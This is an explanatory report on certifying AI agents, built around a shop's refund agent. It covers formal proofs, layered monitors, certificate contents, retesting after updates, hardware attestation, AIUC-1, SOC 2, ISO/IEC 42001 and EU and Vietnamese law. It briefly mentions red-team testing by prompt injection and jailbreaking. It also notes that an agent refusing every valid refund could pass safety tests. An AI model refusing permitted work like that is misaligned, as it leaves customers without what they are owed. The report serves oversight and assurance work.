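The logs contained no examples of the harmful sequences. A simpler filter, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, certified a risk of zero and then let an adversary cause harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's filter treated actions it had no data on as maximally uncertain. Such caution can be restrictive, and in a separate test on a grid, their filter forbade about half of all combinations of state and action.

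The guarantee holds only if the facts the engineer chooses include everything that affects what happens next. Statistical tests can show that a list of facts is inadequate but not that it is complete. The environment must also respond the same way whichever controller acts. A file system does, but fraudsters may change their stories when they find out which language model the shop is using.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

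Some researchers have hoped to extend proofs from small programs to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposed that such a system should have three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

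The world model needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible. For the $200 limit, a running total and a description of the payment service may be enough.

Writing the proofs used to be a major obstacle, but AI has made it much smaller. Language models wrote Moon and Varshney's proofs, and GPT-6 Astra put the far harder Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. This strengthens the case for the programme, but a proof checker cannot verify that the world model is accurate.

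*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that developers could not collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where scientists still do not know what much of our RNA does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. These objections are strong against a proof that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic, but weak against a proof about a payment limit.

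Developers could instead train a world model on data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that engineers can also analyse formally, and cites early work in which researchers measured the error of such models. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions even when a model predicts well. A model of the shop's customers could also be right about 99.9% of them but wrong about the few who are trying to deceive it.

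### A fraudster who breaks no rule

Suppose a customer buys a $150 lamp, receives it undamaged, and sends the shop a photograph of a broken one. The agent confirms the customer's identity, finds the order, checks that the claim is in time, refunds $150 to the original card and logs the payment. The shop loses $150 even though the agent satisfied every rule that the engineers proved it would follow.

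A stricter rule about the same records would not help, because an honest customer whose lamp broke could send the same message and photograph, and the agent's trace would be identical. Any program that decides from the trace alone must therefore refund both customers or refuse both. The engineer can write "never refund an undamaged lamp" in temporal logic, but the program has no access to the lamp's actual condition.

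The shop could collect more evidence. If it required customers to return the lamp first, a program could check that the warehouse had scanned the parcel and an employee had found damage. Honest customers would then wait longer for their money, and the shop would pay for postage and inspection. A fraudster could still break the lamp before returning it.

A proved limit can at least contain the damage. The shop refunds about $400,000 a month, or roughly $13,000 a day, so it might set a daily limit of $20,000 to leave room for busy days. Engineers could prove that the agent never exceeds this limit without having to define fraud. Fraudsters, even as a group, could then take at most $20,000 in a day, which is still 133 times the price of the lamp.

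### Contracts with probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues accept that some parts of an agent's safety can only be probable. They argue that checking at a single stage is not enough, because different checks need information that becomes available at different times. In their example of a care home robot, one layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the rules before it acts. After the robot has observed its surroundings, a second layer checks whether it is certified to work there. A third prevents collisions while it moves.

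Each layer has a contract: if its assumptions hold, it meets its guarantee with a stated probability. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability that all three guarantees hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of three layers works 99% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. A shop with 10,000 refunds a month could still average as many as 300 failures a month.

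The argument for combining checks is convincing, but the case for exactly three layers is weaker. A single monitor that runs again before every action could use all the information available by then. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor would contain the same three stages, so the disagreement is partly about how to count layers. The third stage also suits controlling a robot's movements better than issuing a refund.

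The larger difficulty is finding the probabilities. The paper acknowledges that none of them "is analytically available for LLM agents". Each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual formulas for independent cases do not apply. Developers would have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they changed the language model. If several layers share a model, one flaw in it could make them fail together.

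The shop can avoid some of these problems by testing randomly chosen refunds from start to finish instead of testing each layer separately. It would still struggle to measure how often the agent pays fraudsters, because its records list a successful fraud as an ordinary refund.

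## What a certificate states and when it lapses

By now the shop could have a test result, an audit report and a proof about its refund agent. A certificate brings such evidence together in one signed statement, which a buyer can check without repeating the work. It has to be specific, because "certified safe" doesn't tell the shop which version someone tested, what the agent had permission to do, or how often it failed. A useful certificate might contain these entries:

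| Entry | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, with the exact model version and the current instructions, tools and permissions |
| Operating envelope | Refunds for this shop's goods, up to $200 per order, after an identity check |
| Tests | 628 past requests drawn at random; 60 boundary and hostile cases |
| Results | 2 wrong refunds in the random sample (a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence); no failures in the other cases |
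| Verdict | Approved within the envelope |
| Date and expiry | 1 December 2026; lapses on 1 March 2027, or earlier if a listed part changes |
| Signature | The certifier's digital signature |

If the certificate didn't state the envelope, the vendor could also show it to a shop that lets the agent pay out $2,000. If it didn't state the results, "approved" could mean that the agent failed twice or thirty times. The shop can use the digital signature to check who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the certifier ran the tests.

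### A proposal from June 2026

Tuan and Sanyal propose a "Trust Certificate" that contains most of these entries. Its operating envelope lists permitted actions, subjects, level of autonomy, safety rules and regulations as five separate parts. At the lowest of the four levels of autonomy, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At the third, it acts within limits and escalates doubtful cases, and at the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The refund agent is at the third level.

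The tests come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and business measures. Each regulation produces at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. A rule with a number in it also produces cases just above and below that number. If a shop must accept returns for 30 days, the tests would include returns made just before and just after the deadline. Each permitted action also produces hostile scenarios, such as a customer trying to talk the agent out of a check.

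The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes. An agent that passes 95% or more is approved, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected. Between those thresholds the verdict is conditional, and a person must review the agent before release. Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative and have not compared them with the rate of incidents after release. They also want a higher pass mark for more autonomous agents, but give only one pair of thresholds.

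### The pilot

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot mainly tested the method of writing scenarios. It compared four ways for a language model to write them:

- plain prompting, with only the agent's role and the industry
- persona-based prompting, which combined five types of user with six types of situation
- retrieval-based prompting, with eight passages of text from the ontology
- ontology-based prompting, with the structured description itself, minus 30% of its regulations.

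Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of five settings, such as American healthcare and Vietnamese banking, for a total of 1,800 across all methods. The researchers checked the sets against 125 requirements from laws and official guidance, 25 for each setting. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold, to see whether the scenarios would expose them.

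| Method | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41% | 48% |
| Persona-based | 33.1% | 53% |
| Retrieval-based | 45% | 57% |
| Ontology-based | 48.3% | 40% |

The ontology-based method covered more requirements than the persona-based one (p = 0.0006 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and the advantage held when two other language models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over plain and retrieval-based prompting could be due to chance. The pilot therefore gives little reason to build an ontology if a company can give the model the relevant passages of law.

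The ontology-based method also detected the fewest faults in execution. The researchers found no significant differences in fault detection, and the low figure may be an accident of one model, since the method detected more faults with the other two models (51% and 56%). Every method detected less than 60% of the faults.

The proposal requires a test suite to cover at least 95% of the applicable requirements, and the best method reached about half of that. Each test set had only 30 scenarios, which may explain part of the shortfall, since testing 25 requirements with two scenarios each would take 50. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate required for approval.

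The evidence also isn't independent. One language model judged all the scenarios, and one researcher designed both the ontology and the checklist used to grade it. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The paper discloses all this and reports the unfavourable results in full.

### One grave failure in a good average

Suppose the refund agent passes 96 of 100 scenarios, but one of its four failures is giving a customer's home address to a violent former partner. It would still be approved under the proposal's rule. A second agent that fails six scenarios by quoting last year's return policy would get only a conditional verdict, although most shops would prefer it to the first.

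Tuan and Sanyal describe a real case with the same difficulty. At a Vietnamese bank, they ran an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, without letting its results take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those were all its cases, it passed 93% of them. But the agent's purpose is to catch sanctioned people, and the bank is legally liable when it misses one.

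A certifier can deal with this by listing "red-line" failures that no number of successes can offset. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which an AI assistant drafts legal memos and lawyers correct them. The law firm accepts a memo type only if the upper bound on its rate of serious defects is below 3% and every citation can be traced to a source. Of 200 memos about termination clauses, one has a serious defect. Of 200 about notice periods, 18 do, and two untraceable citations remain.

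If the firm pooled the results, 381 of 400 memos (95.25%) would be free of serious defects, which would be enough for approval under a 95% rule. When the two types are judged separately, the first passes and the second fails. A third verdict is also useful. When memos about termination clauses have two defects in 200 under harder conditions, the upper bound on the defect rate is 3.11%, and the firm records the question as unresolved.

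After 200 test cases without a red-line failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1.5%. If ordinary software can block a failure outright, as with the payment limit, the certificate should cite that software instead of the pass rate.

### What the scenarios leave out

At 48.3% coverage, about 13 of the 25 requirements in each setting had no scenario, so an agent could pass every scenario without being tested on them. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a regulation missing from the ontology creates a systematic blind spot.

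The certificate should therefore report coverage next to the pass rate and list the requirements nobody tested. One easy scenario about identity checks counts as covering that requirement even if it would never reveal a weak check, so the certificate should also report how many planted faults the test suite exposed. A shop that learned its suite missed three faults in five would treat a clean result with more caution.

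### Which changes void a certificate

Tuan and Sanyal tie a certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the ontology version, and a change to any of them invalidates it. This rule is strict, but it could miss a change to instructions stored outside the code. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists more changes that may alter behaviour, including changes to instructions, tools, information sources and outside services. It recommends retesting according to risk.

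Instructions belong on the list because changing them alone can substantially change an agent's behaviour. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested four coding agents with old and revised versions of the same written instructions. On average, the agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often with the revised version. A certificate based on the old instructions would have described the agents wrongly, even though the change was an improvement.

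A change need not void all the evidence, however. For the refund agent, the shop could sort changes like this:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company updates the model | All tests of behaviour | The proof of the payment limit; the permission check |
| The shop rewrites part of the refund policy | Tests of refund decisions, unless a comparison shows no change | The proof; the permission check |
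| A technician lets the order tool edit prices | The permission check, the list of possible harms, and tests that involve orders | The proof that payments on one order total at most $200 |
| Engineers rewrite the payment program | The proof and the tests of payments | Tests of how the agent explains a refusal |
| The shop starts selling furniture | The limit on the failure rate | The proof; the permission check |

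In the furniture case, the agent has not changed. Customers, products and laws can change while version 3.2 stays the same, so a certificate needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes.

### Retesting part of an agent

Most updates have a narrow purpose, but they can also change an agent's behavior elsewhere. If the shop changes only its rule about gift cards, a partial retest limited to gift-card scenarios could miss those other changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) retrained language models for narrow purposes and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions before and after. When they trained models for a subject or a filing rule, only about 7–36% of the changed answers were in the area the update was meant to affect.

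One update taught a model to file science and technology news under business. It worked on the news articles, but it also changed 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions and lowered accuracy on those questions by 10.5 points. The training examples had always listed the options in the same order, so the model had partly learned to prefer option C.

Another update, on medical questions, was harder to detect. Accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. Anyone who compared only average scores would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

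Usama and Qadir propose a test for such side effects. Before the update, the developer declares which requests it should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. The old and new versions then handle the same recent requests, and a program counts the decisions that differ outside the declared area, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If no decision differs in 172 requests, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the update changed at most 2% of decisions outside that area. If 1% actually differ, the test typically takes about 1,070 requests.

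The shop could use this to extend an old certificate. On requests outside the declared area, version 3.3 can make a mistake only if version 3.2 made one too or if the decision changed. If tests put version 3.2's failure rate on those requests at no more than 1%, and the comparison puts the share of changed decisions at no more than 2%, then version 3.3 fails on at most 3% of them. Confidence in the 3% limit is 90%, because either of the other two limits could be wrong. Each further update adds another 2%, so after ten updates the limit would be 21%, and the shop would need a full test long before then.

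The method suits decisions such as whether to pay and how much, but not free text, which varies too much even without an update. When Usama and Qadir regrouped the requests that an unchanged model processed together, 11–21% of its chat responses changed in substance. They also tested retrained models, but editing an agent's instructions may have larger or smaller side effects than retraining.

Some changes matter so little that a quick check is enough. Yeon and colleagues propose a full retest only when an agent's shortlist of tools has shifted. When they added 1,000 harmless tools to a collection of 300, the upper bound on the agents' success rate against misleading tools fell only from 19% to 17%.

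### Proving that the certified version is running

A certificate for version 3.2 is no use to the shop if the vendor is running version 3.4 without telling it. The usual way to identify software is by a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters a single character. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's model, its tools and the hash of its instructions with the approved versions before it runs, and stops the agent if anything doesn't match. The check has been tested only in simulation.

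This protects an honest vendor against mistakes, but a dishonest one could report the approved hashes and run something else. Remote attestation makes this harder by having the processor produce the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how software runs in a protected area of the chip, and the chip calculates a hash of what was loaded there. The chip signs the hash together with a new random number from the person checking. That person verifies the signature, compares the hash with the approved one, and uses the random number to make sure the chip's response isn't an old one being reused.

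Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this to tests of language models. The developer loads the model into the protected area and the auditor loads the test, so neither has to show its files to the other. The hardware signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. When a customer later uses the model, the hardware can also confirm that the answer came from the audited model.

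The prototype ran a small model, compressed to fit in memory, at under 2 tokens a second on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices it lists ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure leaves out the cost of the protected area. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about five times with newer graphics processors that have their own protected areas.

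The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with proof that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On one benchmark the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, so a strict certifier would treat them as different versions.

TRACE is a newer and broader effort, designed for agents. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE developed this open standard. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would govern the standard. OPAQUE sells protected computing (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*), so it gains if buyers demand such records.

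A TRACE record documents an agent's run. The example in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains the model's version, a hash of its parameters, a measurement of the protected environment, a hash of the rules in force, a hash and count of the tool calls, and a verifier's judgement of the evidence. The shop could compare these entries with the certificate, but the example has no separate field for the agent's instructions or memory, so the shop would have to ask whether one of the other hashes covers them. Version 0.1 was a preview for developers, and its format may still change.

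Remote attestation has other gaps. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, warn that most systems check software only when it starts, so they would miss unauthorised code loaded later. They propose repeated checks while the software runs. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent in protected hardware can also acquire new tools without anyone noticing, so the certificate and the check should both include the tool list. The shop still has to trust the company that made the chip.

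Even a perfect record only identifies what ran. If version 3.2, the certified version, pays fraudsters, TRACE would give the shop reliable proof that this version made the payments, but would not prevent them.

### Agents that change every two weeks

Critics of certification can point out that agents change faster than anyone can certify them, as the Claude Code faults showed. If the refund agent's vendor releases an update every two weeks and a certifier needs two months, every certificate will be four versions out of date when it is issued.

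The shop could refuse updates until someone has certified them. This works for a while, but it delays fixes as well as new faults, and a security fix may be urgent. The AI company may also withdraw the old model.

A better reply is to retest continuously. Most of the work in a first certificate goes into writing the scenarios, agreeing on the correct answers and building a safe copy of the shop. For version 3.3, a program can run the same scenarios overnight, compare the decisions with those of version 3.2, and leave only the differences for a person to review. Each update has to trigger a test, because testing only on fixed dates can miss versions. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, requires quarterly tests, but with an update every two weeks, five of the six versions in a quarter could go untested.

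Frequent retesting also raises the chance of passing a bad version by luck. Usama and Qadir limit the total chance of this error to 5% over any number of updates by allowing about 3% for the first version, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth of it for the third, and so on. To show a failure rate below 1% on this schedule, the shop would need 348 test cases without a failure for the first version and 806 for the tenth. Each version also needs fresh held-out cases.

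Continuous retesting therefore answers the objection for anything a program can check, such as payments, permissions and changed decisions. It helps much less with staff interviews, week-long attacks by experts or a review of possible harms, which nobody can repeat every fortnight. A certificate could keep the results of those parts valid for longer and list the changes that would require repeating them, such as a new tool or a higher payment limit. The shop would then look up the current status of version 3.3 before installing it, and stay on version 3.2 if any required test was unfinished.

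## Certification schemes and legal requirements in use

In December 2026, the shop could ask the refund agent's vendor for an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or an entry in STAR, the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security non-profit. Of these, only AIUC-1 requires outsiders to test how an agent behaves.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | STAR |
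|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A named agent and the controls around it | A company's system for managing AI | A company's controls over its information systems | A company's answers about its controls, or its certificates from other schemes |
| Outside tests of the agent | At least every three months | None | None | None of its own |
| Who issues it | AIUC, after an outside audit | A certification body | An accounting firm, as a signed report | The company itself or an outside certifier |
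| How long it lasts | One year | Three years, with yearly checks | It describes a date or a past period | One year for a self-assessment |
| What outsiders can see | The certificate and a badge | The certificate and its scope | Usually nothing without a confidentiality agreement | The registry entry, including the company's answers |

All four schemes are voluntary. The EU and Vietnam require assessments of some AI systems by law, but their strictest rules probably don't apply to an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

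### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in July 2025. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements in the version of 15 July 2026. There are 51, under six principles:

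| Principle | Requirements | An example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can read only the customer data its task needs |
| Security | 10 | It can reach only approved systems |
| Safety | 12 | It gives no medical advice to a customer who mentions an injury |
| Reliability | 4 | It does not invent a return policy or make unauthorised payments |
| Accountability | 15 | The vendor keeps logs and names a person to approve changes |
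| Society | 2 | It does not help anyone plan a cyberattack |

A company does not have to meet all 51 requirements. Some depend on what the agent does, and AIUC treats others as optional, including a system that flags risky outputs for human review and a way for users to stop the agent while it works. Within each requirement, the standard also separates controls that a company should have, such as transaction limits, from those it may add, such as human approval of sensitive actions. A refund agent could therefore hold the certificate even if no employee ever approved a payment.

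AIUC illustrates its standard with the example of an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show the auditor the agent's transaction limits, its records of tool calls, and the settings that restrict it to approved tools. An outside tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The final report would record the pass criteria, the failures, the fixes and the remaining risk, and the buyer would decide whether that risk was acceptable.

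That covers much of what the shop would want from a payment audit. The main gap is that the standard requires "transaction caps" without specifying what a cap should apply to, so a vendor could comply by limiting each payment instead of each order.

The July 2026 version also covers agents that write code. Vendors are expected to keep passwords and access keys out of generated code and to make the agent use secure patterns by default, for example in database queries. One suggested control is to check that any software package the agent recommends exists, because language models sometimes invent package names and an attacker can publish a harmful package under an invented name. These additions matter little for a refund agent that only calls three fixed tools.

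### Hostile tests and ordinary refunds

Six of the requirements call for outside testing. Testers must check for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, invented facts, unsafe tool calls, vulnerability to hostile inputs, and any other risks the vendor has listed. Their methods include prompt injection, jailbreaking, and simulated malicious tool calls.

None of the six measures how often the agent completes an ordinary task correctly. An agent that refused every refund would make no unauthorised payments and could do very well on the tool-call tests, just as an agent that returned empty responses beat a working one on some τ-bench tasks. The vendor can fix this by listing "refuses a valid claim" and "pays the wrong amount" among its own risks, because outside testers must then cover them every quarter. The vendor doesn't have to list them, so the shop should ask to see the list.

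Between the quarterly tests, the vendor has to test important changes itself. The standard's examples of changes that need approval include a new model, a material change to the agent's main instructions, and the addition or removal of safeguards. Its example threshold for other changes is a 10% shift in performance on the company's own tests, which would be very loose for a refund agent. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month could drop from a 99% success rate to 90%, and so fail on 1,000 refunds instead of 100, without reaching the threshold. Most changes large enough to cause such a drop would need approval anyway, and a vendor can set a tighter limit, but the standard doesn't require it to.

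### How a vendor gets certified

Certification takes about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC helps the company fix any gaps and runs the technical tests, and then an auditor examines the evidence. Schellman, a firm that specialises in such audits, became the first accredited auditor on 3 February (Schellman, 2026), and Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, checks a company's policies and operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The auditor writes the report, but AIUC, the startup that writes the standard and runs the tests, also decides who passes and issues the certificate.

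The vendor also has a lot of influence over what the certificate covers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents, which to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC could easily fix this, because its July submission already proposed definitions of an agent and of the whole system around it for the regulators' glossary.

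Several companies announced certifications in 2026. Fieldguide, which sells agents to auditors, was certified in May after an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine, whose agents work on companies' finances, had also been certified. KPMG's American firm also has a certified AI product.

These companies describe themselves as the first in some category, such as audit platforms, financial operations or the Big Four accounting firms. That is natural for a scheme less than two years old, but it doesn't show how hard the tests are. The shop would learn more from the number of applicants that failed, though a failure rate of zero would be ambiguous because AIUC helps applicants fix weaknesses before testing them.

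### Pass rates that stay private

Testing under AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, according to *What is AIUC-1* by ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that has been through the process. *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, explains that a certified company receives a certificate valid for 12 months, a badge, and an audit report with the test results. The vendor therefore owns the report containing the figures a buyer would most like to see.

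The standard's requirements set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test cases, and the standard does not call for companies to publish their results. One of its security requirements suggests that companies limit public disclosure of technical details, including "performance metrics", to avoid helping attackers. This makes sense when the results describe a working attack, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that an agent made no unauthorised payments in 600 attempts.

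The number of attempts matters as much as the pass rate. An agent that withstood all of 60 attacks and one that withstood all of 600 would both have a 100% pass rate, but under the zero-failure rule, the upper bound on the attackers' success rate would be 4.9% for the first and 0.5% for the second. A shop that asks for the report should therefore check the counts in each category. It should also check the latest quarterly test results because, as Zeltser points out, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

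### SOC 2 and the accountants' joint offer

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria for SOC 2. Licensed accountants use them to examine a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a "type 1" report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a "type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

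Processing integrity is the most relevant category for refunds, because it concerns whether a system processes things completely, accurately and with authorisation. Suppose the vendor compares payments with approved refunds every evening. The accountant might pick 25 evenings and confirm that someone made the comparison and followed up any differences. This would be useful evidence about the control, but it would not show how many refunds were wrong. The comparison would miss a refund that the agent approved against policy, because the payment and the approval would match.

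As of August 2026, the SOC 2 criteria contained nothing specific to AI. The AICPA then opened a consultation on new criteria, described in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and automated decisions. Points of focus help an accountant apply a criterion, and a company does not have to satisfy every one. The consultation closes on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. For most of 2027, a vendor can therefore still give a customer a new SOC 2 report that follows the old criteria. The AICPA is also consulting on how companies must describe their systems in these reports, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on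 Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the two organisations call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud (2026), in *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

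The two halves of the joint review complement each other because they catch different problems. An accountant might find that a former employee of the vendor can still log in to the payment system, which sending the agent hostile messages would not reveal. A tester might find that the agent obeys orders hidden in a customer's message, even though every employee's access is in order. But neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 requires a count of wrong decisions on ordinary requests, so the shop may not find one in the joint review.

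### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To meet it, a company needs a policy on AI, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, measurable objectives, internal audits and regular reviews by management. The certifier checks that the company has these things and uses them.

The company largely sets its own targets. The refund agent's vendor could set a target of at most 5% wrong refunds, measure the rate every month, investigate whenever it goes above the target, and earn a certificate. A shop that needs a rate below 1% would have to ask what the target was.

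Zeltser advises buyers to check for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. There is a good argument for this, since a quality management system is optional in AIUC-1 but is the whole subject of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 also has more developed checks on certifiers. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, whereas AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

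STAR differs from both because its main strength is that it makes information public. At the first level, a vendor fills in a long questionnaire about its security controls and publishes the answers in the registry, where the shop can read them before contacting the vendor. The answers are the vendor's own, so a vendor that misunderstands its own permissions will publish the mistake in good faith. At higher levels, the registry lists certificates from outside assessors.

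The Cloud Security Alliance now marks which companies in the registry hold AIUC-1 certificates. The mark makes certified vendors easier to find, but it isn't an independent assessment of their agents, because the alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and the mark is based on the same tests and audit as the certificate.

### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no separate category for agents. It classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Annex III lists the purposes that make a system "high-risk", which include decisions about hiring, exam results, access to public benefits, and credit, but not handling refunds for a shop.

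A small change of purpose can change how the law classifies an agent. The shop would have a high-risk system if it also used the agent to judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, but not if it used the agent to detect financial fraud, which Annex III exempts. The shop might also take on the vendor's legal duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, even if someone else built it.

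Most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. For the instalment agent, the provider would follow the procedure in Annex VI:

1. Check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Check the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. Check that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.
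4. Sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

In conformity assessment, this is called a first-party declaration. Before the system goes on sale, no outsider has to test it or read its documentation, although authorities can demand the documents later.

Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, assess systems in two main situations. The first is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces, although the provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has accepted for this purpose) or equivalent specifications. The second is AI that forms a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, for which product law already requires an outside assessor. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III and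 five for those in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless it is a change to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU originally planned to apply them to systems used for the purposes in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

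Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until that October, when one on quality management did. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give that presumption. It addresses an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, so an ISO certificate is at most partial preparation for the Act.

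Article 15 of the Act would give buyers information that the voluntary schemes leave out. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number, a sample size or a confidence level, and a provider could still choose easy cases. But a buyer of the instalment agent would at least have a written figure to question and to hold the provider to.

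The Act's main requirement for the refund agent is much lighter, and the vendor can check compliance itself. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that talk to people so that it is clear they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious.

### Vietnam's law and the American initiative

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the science ministry of those they classify as high or medium. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment. If it is on a government list, a recognised body must certify it before use. Otherwise, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an assessor.

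Systems already in operation when the law took effect on 1 March 2026 have extra time to comply. Those in finance, health and education have until 1 September 2027, and the rest have until 1 March 2027. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank whose agent missed two matches on a sanctions list. The bank could use the extra time only for a system it was already operating when the law took effect, and any agent it introduced afterwards would have to comply from the start.

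The United States has no comparable national requirement for agents. Its standards agency, NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Common ways to identify agents and limit their authority would make later audits easier, because auditors could check permissions the same way for every vendor. But the initiative issues no certificates. NIST's older AI risk management framework is also guidance, and Zeltser notes that it offers no direct route to certification. The AI laboratories' agreement to hire outside auditors is voluntary and applies to the companies that build the models, so it does not bind the refund agent's vendor.

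### The refund agent's three claims

Suppose the vendor holds every document that it can get and shows them all to the shop. They would support its three claims to very different degrees:

| Document | It can handle a refund | It fails on fewer than 1 in 100 | It never pays more than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate and report | Indirectly, from the traces of the tests | Only if the vendor listed wrong refunds as a risk and the testers drew ordinary cases at random | Good evidence, if the cap covers the whole order |
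| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No evidence | Evidence that the vendor manages quality, but no rate | Evidence that the vendor reviews changes, but none about the limit |
| SOC 2 report | No direct evidence | Some evidence about controls, if it covers processing integrity | Good evidence, if the accountant tested the control that enforces the limit |
| STAR self-assessment | No evidence | No evidence | At most the vendor's own description |

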